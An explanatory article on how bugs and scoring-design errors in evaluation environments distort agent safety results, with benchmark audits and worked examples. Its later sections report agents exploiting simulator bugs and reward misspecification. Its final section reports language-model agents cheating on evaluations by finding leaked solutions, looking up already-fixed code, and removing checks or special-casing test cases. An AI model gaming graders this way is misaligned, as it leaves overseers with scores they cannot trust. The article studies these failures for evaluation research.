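# How implementation bugs in evaluation environments distort conclusions about agent safety

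## What an evaluation environment is and what counts as a bug in it

An AI agent is a program that takes actions over many steps to complete a task, such as a controller that steers a simulated robot or a language model that reads files and types commands. To test whether an agent behaves safely, researchers usually start with software that imitates real machinery or customers rather than the real thing. They let the agent act in it and count what goes wrong. This software is called the evaluation environment. It includes everything the agent acts in and everything that scores it: the simulator or tools, the starting state, the interface, the logs, and the grader, which is the code or model that turns a run into a score or verdict.

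A result such as "this agent acted unsafely in half of the tasks" is thus the output of a program, which may have bugs. Some bugs cause a crash, and somebody notices. A silent bug raises no error and produces a plausible number, which can go straight into a paper or a decision to release the agent.

### A run from start to finish

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) introduced an interface that many of the field's environments share. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes its maintained successor, which is built around two functions. `reset` puts the environment in a starting state and begins an episode, meaning one run. The simulation moves forward only when `step` is called with the agent's action.

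Both functions correspond to parts of a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that sees only part of its world. In this model, μ is the distribution of starting states, O is the observation function, T is the transition function and R is the reward function. `reset` draws a state s from μ and returns an observation from O(s). `step` takes an action a, draws the next state s′ from T(s, a), and returns a new observation from O(s′) together with the reward R(s, a, s′). Each of these four components is implemented in code, and each can be wrong on its own. For example, a bug in O misreports a correct state to the agent, while a bug in T produces an incorrect state that O then reports accurately.

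Safe reinforcement learning counts unsafe events as a cost, separate from the reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the aim as finding the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected reward J^R(π) among those whose expected cost J^C(π) is at or below a limit b. The suite's simplest robot, Point, has motion sensors that return twelve numbers, and it acts by sending two, one to move forward or back and one to turn. In the Goal task, the robot drives to a target, and then a new one appears at another random location. The suite's obstacles include hazards, which are areas that incur cost when the robot enters them, and vases, which are fragile objects that incur cost when the robot touches or moves them.

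Ji and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode. On the first level of the Goal task with Point, an algorithm that ignores cost averaged 48.20. Of two algorithms that try to respect the limit, CPO breached it with an average of 27.44 and RCPO met it with 24.66. A bug that failed to record three units of cost per episode would lower CPO's average to 24.44, which would meet the limit and look like an ordinary result.

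An episode can end by termination or truncation, which are easy to confuse. Termination happens when the environment reaches a final state, such as a robot arriving or falling over, while truncation happens when time runs out. The original Gym had a single "done" flag for both, and Towers and colleagues separated them because learning algorithms must treat them differently. After termination, the value of what follows is zero because there is no further reward to expect, but after truncation the algorithm has to estimate what would have followed. This difference can affect how careful the trained agent is. In their example of a car race of n laps, if the episode terminates after the last lap, an agent loses nothing by crossing the line on course for a crash. If the episode is truncated there instead, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on, which is slower and safer.

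Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *µPRL*, examined 2,787 posts from question-and-answer sites and code repositories and classified the real faults they found. In five, developers had set termination or timeout flags wrongly, and in another five they had failed to reset or close the environment. Automatic resets can also cause mistakes. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a recent library with the same two flags, resets the environment automatically when an episode ends. The observation it returns at that point already belongs to the next episode. The last observation of the finished episode is stored separately in `info`, where users can miss it if they don't know to look.

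Language-model agents go through the same stages, implemented differently. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) contains 356 tasks, each of which is a Docker image (a packaged, isolated computer). The image holds the starting files and websites, the task description, the behaviour of simulated colleagues and customers, and a grading script. The model works through a scaffold, the code that lets it act as an agent. It observes text, and it acts by running shell commands and Python, using a browser and sending messages. These actions change the state inside the image, so a file that the agent deletes is really gone.

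Grading happens after the run, with no running reward or cost. A Python script inspects the final state and returns 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. A second language model, GPT-4.1, reads the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and results, and assigns one of four labels: safe, failure, complete but unsafe, or incomplete and unsafe. The script does not detect harm that the agent attempted but failed to cause, and it cannot distinguish a careful agent from one that failed before reaching the danger. By the judge model's count, 35–49% of tasks ended before the agent met anything dangerous, typically because it could not navigate a website, log in or use a tool properly. The script scores all of those runs as safe.

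Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore exclude such runs when they compute unsafe rates. For o3-mini, the script found harm in 32% of the runs that reached the risk. Counting all tasks, including the 43% where the run never reached the risk, would lower that rate to about 18%. A false-safe error is recording unsafe behaviour, or a run that tested nothing, as safe, and a false-unsafe error is recording safe behaviour, or a broken run, as unsafe.

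*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes the language-model case in notation close to that of reinforcement learning. A run starts from state s₀ and produces a trajectory τ and a final state s_T. A verifier inspects both and returns 1 only if the agent's executed actions and their visible effects confirm the violation. Malicious text planted in a prompt or a tool result does not count by itself.

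The harness is the code that runs an evaluation, triggers the grading and stores the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a widely reusable harness built from datasets, agents, tools and scorers, with over 200 ready-made evaluations. Shared parts save work, but a fault in one can affect every evaluation that uses it. Logs matter most when someone doubts the score. Brockman and colleagues made Gym record every step and reset by default, and promised a new version number for any change to an environment because results from before and after the change would not be comparable.

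### Bugs, bad rules and honest shortcuts

A score can be misleading even when the code is correct. An implementation bug is code that does not do what its designers wrote down or told users it does. A specification error is a written rule that is coded correctly but does not capture what the designers wanted. A disclosed simplification is a deliberate departure from reality that the designers tell users about, or tell the agent about where it matters.

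*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known specification error, which occurred in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI was using in an internal benchmark for racing. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players. Debugging would not have revealed the mistake, because the game ran exactly as coded and the error was in choosing its score as a stand-in for racing.

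Simplifications are common and mostly harmless. Towers and colleagues state that the classic control tasks in Gymnasium, such as balancing a pole on a cart, neglect collisions and contact forces. Vijayvargiya and colleagues run local copies of a file-sharing site, a code-hosting site and an issue tracker so that no agent can post harmful content to a live platform. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may transfer poorly to complex real-world applications. Such choices limit the conclusions a result supports without making it false. An undisclosed omission, however, counts as a bug, for instance when a simulated tool is described to the agent as doing more than its code does.

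*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) draws the lines differently. It applies the term to any behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, including the exploitation of simulator bugs. In one of its cases, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The paper treats the bug as incidental, since the designers held a false assumption about the simulator's physics, just as the designers of a real traffic system might wrongly assume that its software has no security holes.

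That view is reasonable for someone who designs agents, since the agent does the same thing in both cases, but the narrower terms are more useful to someone who has to repair an evaluation or decide whether to believe it. Comparing the code with its description can expose a bug. It can't expose a specification error, because the code matches the description, so someone has to ask what the designers intended. A bug also makes the published account of the measurement untrue, whereas a specification error leaves the account true but undermines the conclusion readers draw from it.

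The distinction is only as clear as the documentation, though. In the car race example, suppose the code sets the truncation flag after the last lap. The flag is a bug if the race is documented as ending there, but correct if the documentation describes a time limit. If the documentation specifies neither, nothing settles whether the flag is a bug. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that every environment come with a contract that specifies its details, including the units of observations, the bounds on actions, the definitions of reward and cost, and the rules for termination and truncation. Testers can then check the code against the contract.

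### Testing without an answer key

Even with a contract, it can be hard to know that an output is wrong. A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to determine what the correct output would have been. For a program that squares its input, the oracle is trivial because the output for i should be i². *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) surveys what testers do when they have no such simple oracle. In its terms, an oracle is sound if everything it passes is correct, and complete if it passes everything that is correct. In general no oracle can be both, and an unsound one lets faults through while an incomplete one raises false alarms.

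Some oracles come from a formal specification, and others from another source, such as an earlier version of the program. Implicit oracles catch only obvious failures such as crashes, so they miss silent faults. When none of these is enough, a person has to judge the output.

*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) lists simulators, along with compilers and search engines, among the programs for which an oracle may not exist or may be impractical to use. Safety evaluations have this problem acutely because the right answer is what researchers are trying to find out. If a robot's episodes average a cost of 23, researchers can't tell from that number alone that it should have been 31.

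Testers get around this with partial oracles, which can check only some inputs or some properties. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Differential testing looks for differences between two implementations, versions or records given the same input. Demonstration-based testing runs behaviour whose correct score is known in advance and checks that the environment gives that score. The behaviour is often a reference solution, which is the benchmark authors' own action sequence and should earn full marks.

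To measure how well such tests catch bugs, researchers add bugs to the environment on purpose, because nobody has a complete list of the ones already there. Each added bug, called a mutant, is typically a tiny edit, such as changing a plus to a minus or deleting a line. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests detect.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compares 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. Of the real faults, 73% were coupled to mutants, meaning roughly that tests that catch the mutants also catch the fault. Another 10% would need new or stronger kinds of mutant, and 17% had no corresponding mutants. A test suite's mutation score also correlated more strongly with its ability to find real faults than the share of code it executed did.

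That is decent support, and the size of the gap is known, but none of the five programs was a simulator, and the percentages may well differ for one. Thomas and colleagues sensibly derived 15 kinds of mutant from the real reinforcement learning faults in their collection, and implemented eight of those kinds. But their tool assesses tests of trained agents, not tests of the environment around the agent.

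### A 5×5 grid with three faults

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. A robot starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach the goal in the bottom right. It moves one tile at a time, up, down, left or right. The episode terminates at the goal and is truncated after 20 steps. The written rule assigns a cost of 1 to each step onto a wet tile, and an episode counts as safe if its total cost is at most 2.

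| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | start | | wet | wet | |
| **Row 2** | | | | | |
| **Row 3** | | | | | |
| **Row 4** | | | | | |
| **Row 5** | | vase | | | goal (wet) |

Two routes along the edges take eight steps each. The upper route runs right along row 1 and then down column 5. It crosses two wet tiles and ends on the wet goal, so its correct cost is 3 and it is unsafe. The lower route runs down column 1 and then right along row 5. Only its last step lands on a wet tile, so its correct cost is 1 and it is safe under the written rule.

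Fault A swaps row and column when the code looks up wet tiles. As a result, the environment penalizes the robot for crossing the dry tiles in rows 3 and 4 of column 1 and lets it cross the wet tiles in row 1 without penalty. The goal lies on the diagonal, where row and column are equal, so its penalty stays correct. Fault A would have no effect on a map whose wet tiles were symmetric about that diagonal.

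Fault B omits the cost of the last step because the loop that adds up the cost stops as soon as the episode ends. The fault matters only when the last step lands on a wet tile, which happens whenever a robot reaches this goal.

Fault C is a specification error. The designers also want the vase in row 5 left unbroken, but they forgot to include this in the specification. The code follows the specification as written, so it gives no penalty for breaking the vase. The lower route goes through the vase.

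## How an environment fault changes a safety score

In the grid example, Fault A reverses both verdicts by recording the upper route's cost of 3 as a safe 1 and the lower route's cost of 1 as an unsafe 3. A robot that always takes the upper route would score 0% unsafe, and one that always takes the lower route would score 100%, when the correct scores are 100% and 0%. A robot that alternated between the routes would score 50%, which is correct even though every verdict behind it is wrong. Fault B records the upper route's cost as 2 instead of 3, a false-safe error, and correctly leaves the lower route marked safe.

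One formula covers all of these cases. Let p be the true share of unsafe runs, s the share of unsafe runs that the environment records as unsafe, and w the share of safe runs that it wrongly records as unsafe. The reported unsafe rate is

r = s·p + w·(1 − p)

A correct environment has s = 1 and w = 0. On these two routes, Fault A has s = 0 and w = 1, so r = 1 − p. False-safe errors lower s and reduce the reported rate, while false-unsafe errors raise w and increase it. When both occur, their effects can cancel out. If s and w are known and differ, the true rate is p = (r − w)/(s − w). Usually, people know only a range for each. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) studies language models as raters and converts such ranges into bounds on the true rate, an approach it traces to Horowitz and Manski (1995).

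### Runs that tested nothing

Other faults leave the grader nothing to judge, such as when a tool crashes, a login page never loads, or the parser rejects the model's output. Let f be the share of runs that break this way, and u the unsafe rate among the valid runs. If the grader counts broken runs as safe, the reported unsafe rate is u(1 − f). If it counts them as unsafe, the reported rate is u(1 − f) + f.

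| | Valid runs | Unsafe among valid runs | Reported if broken = safe | Reported if broken = unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| **Agent B** | 60% | 20% | 12% | 52% |

When broken runs are counted as safe, B's unsafe rate is 12%, and B looks safer than A. If every run had worked, B's rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 52%, depending on how many of the broken runs would have been unsafe. B is safer than A only if fewer than 7.5% of those runs would have been unsafe. Among B's working runs, 20% were unsafe, so B is probably the more dangerous agent, although the data don't prove it.

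The distance between the two bounds is always f, whatever u is. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran tried such worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953, but abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful. That objection is fair when f is large, but the bounds lose little precision when f is small. For example, *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a test of image recognition with one response missing out of 500 images, bounds accuracy between 51.4% and 51.6%.

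Evaluators can also drop broken runs and report u. This is accurate only if the broken runs would have gone like the others, which is often doubtful. For instance, runs that hit a step limit are long, and long runs may give the agent more chances to do harm. When the environment is at fault and the agent is still available, it's better to fix the environment and repeat the runs.

### Faults that hit some agents harder than others

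If the same share of runs, f, breaks for every agent and the grader counts those runs as safe, every agent's unsafe rate is multiplied by 1 − f. The ranking of the agents and the ratios between their rates don't change. But the measured rates are too low, which matters if a developer has set a maximum unsafe rate for release. With 40% of runs broken for everyone, agents with unsafe rates of 15% and 20% would have measured rates of 9% and 12%.

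A fault that affects A and B unequally can reverse their safety ranking. If A has no broken runs, B looks safer than A when f exceeds 1 − u_A/u_B. In the example above, that threshold is a quarter of B's runs. If the two rates were 19% and 20%, a fault in just over 5% of B's runs would be enough. A grader that runs in only half of one scaffold's episodes can therefore easily determine which scaffold looks safer.

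The overall share of broken runs isn't very informative, because the failures can be concentrated in a few models. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks eighteen models by how repetitive their writing is, is missing only 1.15% of its outputs, but two models account for 217 of the 232 missing outputs. Rescoring on only the scenarios that every model had completed changed the positions of seven models in the middle of the ranking, though no model moved outside its published rank interval.

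*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an international group of AI safety institutes and government offices tested two agents on fraud and data leakage in English and eight other languages. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up, and some tools then failed. This implementation bug can't affect the English originals. In Telugu, about 14% of one model's data-leakage tasks ended in technical failure, compared with 1.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 18% in Telugu and 11.6% in English.

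The first model's overall pass rate was also about 25% lower in Telugu, but it is hard to tell how much of that drop reflects safety. The scoring rules counted technical failures on some harmless tasks as fails. Annotators could mark a run "NA" when a failure made safety impossible to judge, but those runs stayed in the denominator of the pass rate and so lowered it too. The models also caused some of the failures themselves by turning names back into English letters, so the names no longer matched the translated tools.

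Worst-case bounds also work for comparisons, if all the missing results are filled in to favour one side and then the other. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) does this for 270 comparisons between ways of describing a person to a model that has to predict the person's survey answers. In 256 of them, the missing answers could not have reversed the direction of the difference in the sample. Only 102 still had a clear direction once the calculation also allowed for sampling error, so the bounds don't replace a confidence interval.

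### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether a developer choosing between models could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks, using each one's official code and scorer, on up to 22 models from 2024–25, once per model. In R-Judge, a model labels stored records of agents' runs as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, and AgentHarm gives an agent harmful multi-step tasks. R-Judge produced usable results for 21 models, InjecAgent for 22 and AgentHarm for 19. AgentDojo covered only five models, too few for a conclusion.

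On InjecAgent, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%. Wang and colleagues scored only the valid outputs but also published each model's score under the other two conventions. The table shows four of the models. Scores are the percentage of attacks resisted, so higher is safer.

| Model | Valid outputs | Invalid dropped | Invalid = safe | Invalid = attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
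| **o3-mini** | 300 of 300 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | 297 of 300 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| **Nova-Pro** | 275 of 300 | 60.4 | 63.7 | 55.3 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 116 of 300 | 31.9 | 73.7 | 12.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B resisted fewer than a third of the attacks when its output was valid. If invalid outputs count as safe, its score rises above those of Nova-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Dropping invalid outputs isn't neutral either, because they were not a random sample: models that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to produce valid output more often (a rank correlation of 0.55). In this audit, the choice between counting invalid outputs as safe and dropping them changed the size of InjecAgent's correlations with other measures, but no qualitative conclusion.

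R-Judge has a different weakness. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Take a model that answers "unsafe" every time. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals π, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its score is therefore

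F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record as safe. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, the most of any model, and scored 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4%, but the published figures imply that its F1 was also about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, where always giving the same answer would score 0.5.

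These are problems with the scoring design, not implementation bugs. The F1 code computes F1 correctly, but choosing F1 as the headline score was a specification error. How to treat invalid outputs is also a design choice, although a parser bug could have caused some of those outputs. The audit found one discrepancy with the documentation: R-Judge's paper and instructions describe 569 records, but the released files contain 571. This difference is far too small to affect the results above.

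### Too weak to do harm

An incompetent agent can score almost as well as a safe one on AgentHarm. The benchmark grades each harmful task on several criteria, and Wang and colleagues define safety as one minus the average share of criteria the agent met. Suppose an agent agrees to run a scam, meets one of five criteria and then gets stuck because it can't write a valid tool call. It scores 0.8 on that task, close to the 1.0 it would get for refusing. The benchmark records refusals separately, but this score doesn't include them. This too is a specification error if someone reads the score as a measure of willingness to refuse.

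Among the 18 models that completed all three of the larger benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, despite being one of the weakest models in the group. It may have often refused tasks or often failed at them, and the score doesn't separate the two. Weak models don't always score well, though. Mistral-Nemo did even worse on graduate-level science questions, and its AgentHarm safety score was only 0.35.

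Better evidence that the score measures more than incompetence comes from Wang and colleagues. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm safety and refusing harmful requests in a chat test without tools. The estimate is based on 19 models and is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two further models had no usable AgentHarm result. For one of them, Command-R, the saved record was not enough to distinguish the model's behaviour from problems in routing its requests. Wang and colleagues tried every combination of scores from 0 to 1 for the two models, in steps of 0.01, and the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But if both had scored 0.90, the interval would have included zero, so the missing results leave the finding in some doubt.

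A better test gives the agent a permitted version of the same task. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, built four versions of each workflow, varying whether the task looks risky and whether the agent is allowed to do it. If an agent completes the permitted version and stops at the forbidden one, inability can't explain the difference. (If no agent can complete the permitted version, the environment itself deserves a check.)

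SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, scored 73.4% for safety in these tests, slightly above Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct's 73.0%. Its utility, the share of tasks it handled correctly, was 2.6%, against 34.9% for Granite. A proper refusal of a forbidden task can count as handling it correctly, so SmolLM3-3B can't have refused properly very often, and most of its apparent safety must come from failing at tasks. The matched tasks also show excessive caution in strong models. GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky.

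### Broken runs that count as unsafe

A fault can also make an agent look worse than it is. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in five scaffolds (called harnesses in the paper) on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or answering an email. The December edition covers 84,600 attempts. Each task has pass-or-fail criteria, some for correctness and some for safety. In 17.1% of attempts, the agent failed at least one safety criterion.

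An agent can fail some of these safety criteria by producing nothing, so a run that crashes before writing its answer can be scored as unsafe. The criterion the agent failed most often requires its plan to cover a child's pickup from school, and a plan that never mentions the pickup fails. Koc and colleagues judge that an omission can fail five of the ten most-failed safety criteria on the tasks they chose for public release.

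In 940 attempts the agent failed every criterion, which Koc and colleagues take as a sign that it delivered no work. Their exported data doesn't show whether the agent, the scaffold or the infrastructure caused any particular failure. These attempts make up only 1.1% of the total, but by the published percentages, four of the 94 combinations of model and scaffold account for more than half of them.

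The worst case is Meta's Muse Wonder Full in the scaffold Claude Code, where 18.9% of attempts failed every criterion. The model's safety failure rate there was 26.0%, compared with 10.3–13.4% in the other four scaffolds. Without these suspect attempts, it would be about 9%, the lowest of the five. The same correction moves Pi from second-worst scaffold on safety, with an average failure rate of 17.4%, to best, at 15.7%, but the corrected averages are all within a percentage point of one another, so the order means little.

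Dropping these attempts could hide real failures, because a model that gives up or deletes its own work has failed. A log of infrastructure errors and retries would show in many cases whether the environment or the model was at fault, but the export doesn't include one. The judge model's verdicts are also somewhat uncertain. In a blind check on safety criteria, people agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. This suggests that it tends to mark safe behavior as unsafe, though 17 fails is a very small sample.

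### When benchmarks disagree

If faults can reorder agents, it's natural to suspect one whenever two benchmarks rank them differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks and compared twelve models' results on four of them: AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 (p = 0.94), on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

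Most of this conflict could arise without any fault in the environments. Refusing a criminal request and ignoring a planted instruction are different abilities, and results from small groups of models are erratic. Wang and colleagues first found a strong trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they had 18 models (+0.02). The value of W also overstates the conflict, because ten of the twelve models scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark provides almost no ranking to compare with the others.

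AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test resistance to planted instructions, yet GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for 100% of the attacks on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo result to highly capable agents that follow every instruction, including planted ones. They point out that models ranked similarly across four of AgentDojo's simulated workspaces. But the rankings would also match if a fault affected all the workspaces alike. One possible fault is that the code that converts AgentDojo's security score into an attack success rate might count failed attacks as successes and successful ones as failures. Grading one run in which the attack is known to have failed would show whether it does.

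Li and colleagues also argue that more realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour, which would be worrying because 34 of the 40 benchmarks use simple sandboxes and only five use containers with real tools or live systems. They contrast OpenAgentSafety, where agents given harmless requests were unsafe in 50–86% of cases, with ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools and the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the tasks and models differ too. The denominators may also differ, because OpenAgentSafety's rates leave out the many runs that never reached the danger. Counting those runs as safe would lower its lowest figure from 50% to roughly 30%, much closer to ToolEmu's. Realism may well matter, but measuring how much would require running the same agents on the same tasks in both kinds of environment.

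## Bugs that agents found and exploited

The share of unsafe runs that an environment records as unsafe, s, can fall as developers train an agent in that environment, because training favours whatever behaviour the environment scores too generously. The formula for the reported unsafe rate doesn't account for this change, since it treats s as a fixed property of the software.

Fault A in the grid example, which reverses the verdicts on both routes, is the worst case of this. Suppose a robot picks between the routes at random, and its developers then train it to keep its recorded cost within the limit. It learns to take the unsafe upper route every time. Both the reported and true unsafe rates start at 50%, but training lowers the reported rate to 0% while raising the true rate to 100%.

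### Why training finds rare errors

A bug can have this effect even if it almost never occurs by accident. Suppose an exploit turns up in one run in 10,000 and earns twice the normal score, and each round of training repeats behaviours in proportion to their scores. The ratio of runs with the exploit to runs without it then doubles every round, and after 14 rounds most runs contain it. A person who tried out the environment a few hundred times before training would probably never have seen it.

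Real training methods differ in detail, but they tend to amplify rare exploits. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, which tests many random variations of a network and moves towards the best. Each round tested 798 variants and combined the top 50, weighted by rank. By the published formula, the best variant supplies about 8% of the next update, although it is 0.13% of the variants tested. Because the weight depends only on rank, a variant that happens to find an exploit and ranks first gets that 8% whether it beats the next variant's score by a little or by a factor of forty.

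Simulated physics is particularly prone to exploitable bugs because it is always an approximation. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts of programs that evolved in unexpected ways, several involving bugs. They chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

### Simulated bodies and arcade games

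In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and selected them for swimming speed. His simulator first used Euler's method, which advances in small time steps and treats velocities and forces as constant within each step. The error is small for slow movements and larger for fast ones. For a weight on a frictionless spring, the simplest version of the method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where ω is the rate of oscillation and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.1, the energy doubles in about 70 steps, when it should stay constant. Some of Sims's creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and used the energy created by this error to move fast through the water. Anyone who saw only their speeds would have thought they were excellent swimmers.

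A later simulator, which Cheney and colleagues used to evolve soft robots, had a related weakness. To save computing time, it used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their undersides sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them back out, which made them vibrate quickly across the floor. Cheney's team had to raise the minimum body size, increase damping at the ground and change how the simulator set its time step.

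The clearest false-safe error in the collection dates from 1997. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and the score rewarded low forces on the plane, cable and pilot. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked so violently that the calculated force exceeded the largest number the program could store, and the simulator recorded it as zero. Anyone reading the scores would have picked these controllers as the gentlest. Feldt became suspicious only because the task should have been hard. This type of bug, called an overflow error, still occurs. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, an online catalogue of such cases, lists a 2021 experiment in which a simulated runner spun until an overflow registered it as very fast.

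A bug can also make a task harder without lowering the final score. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen changed the simulator for a robot arm and accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. Their networks still learned to reach the target by whipping the elbow back, which turned the whole robot through inertia. The researchers noticed the bug only because training took five times as long as before.

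Arcade games have similar bugs. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. The best network that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained finished the first level and then jumped around apparently at random. For reasons they could not explain, the game didn't move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the network scored nearly a million points by the time limit. The previous best score was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues.

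The trick failed in 22 of the 30 test games, which differed only in how they started, and those games ended with low scores. The network's published average of 263,242 therefore suggests an extraordinary player but doesn't reflect a typical game. The large spread around that average, ±433,050, was a visible sign of this. Two other training runs of the same algorithm averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

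The same study produced a Qbert agent that repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The sources disagree about whether this was a bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points from the enemy's death to gain an extra life. If so, the game worked as coded, as CoastRunners did. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that the game failed to count the agent's death, which would be a bug. The score is the same either way, so only the game's code or written rules could settle the question.

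### Surfing on boxes and walking through walls

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulation with movable boxes and ramps. Late in training, seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could grip it and carry it along. Hiders responded by locking every box in place before building a shelter. Packt Hub, a technology news site, also reports that hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area.

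In this case, it was hard to tell from the score what the agents had learned. According to OpenAI, where the work was done, the two teams received exactly opposite rewards, so a gain for one could come from a clever strategy, a physics exploit or a weak opponent. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence against surfing, probably because small teams ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues describe surfing as exploiting a small inaccuracy in the environment's design. No written rule seems to have required agents to stay on the floor, so surfing is a borderline case between a bug and a specification error.

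In AntMaze, a widely used task, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant has to find its way through a maze. Gymnasium-Robotics user abagaria (2025) reported in issue 259, *Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, that the ant could pass through the walls. This was rare at first, but the ant was learning with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and it came to do this more and more reliably. The bonus probably rewarded the fault directly, since the inside of a wall is a very unfamiliar place.

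The user found the problem by plotting the ant's recorded positions over a map of the maze. One path entered the wall near the start and came out near the goal. The run would have counted as solving the maze, perhaps unusually quickly. If researchers used such a maze to test whether an agent respects barriers, and penalized each recorded collision, an undetected collision could also make the run look safe. The issue gives no crossing rates and describes only one training setup, so it doesn't show how much published AntMaze results are affected.

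### Language-model agents

A language-model agent can find a flaw in its environment within a single run, rather than over thousands of rounds, because it can read the files and try things out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, used a language-model tool to search its old evaluation logs for cases where agents had exploited such flaws, and people then checked every successful case. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how it is implemented, which makes the measurement invalid. This includes solution contamination, where the agent gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring code without doing the task.

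CAISI's figures are lower bounds on the share of runs that succeeded through cheating. The figure was 0.3% on Cybench, where agents break into practice systems to find a hidden string called a flag. GPT-5 cheated three times and o3 once, by finding published solutions on the internet. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file. The leftover solution was an implementation bug, whereas leaving internet access open was a choice that made sense for installing software but undermined this test.

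In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair faults in real programs. CAISI's results cover five models with 498 tasks each. In two runs (0.1% of the total), o3 succeeded after looking up a newer version of the program in which the fault was already fixed. In another five (0.2%), o4-mini passed by removing checks or adding special code for the test cases. Those five runs were 1% of o4-mini's total, and CAISI found no such grader gaming by the other four models.

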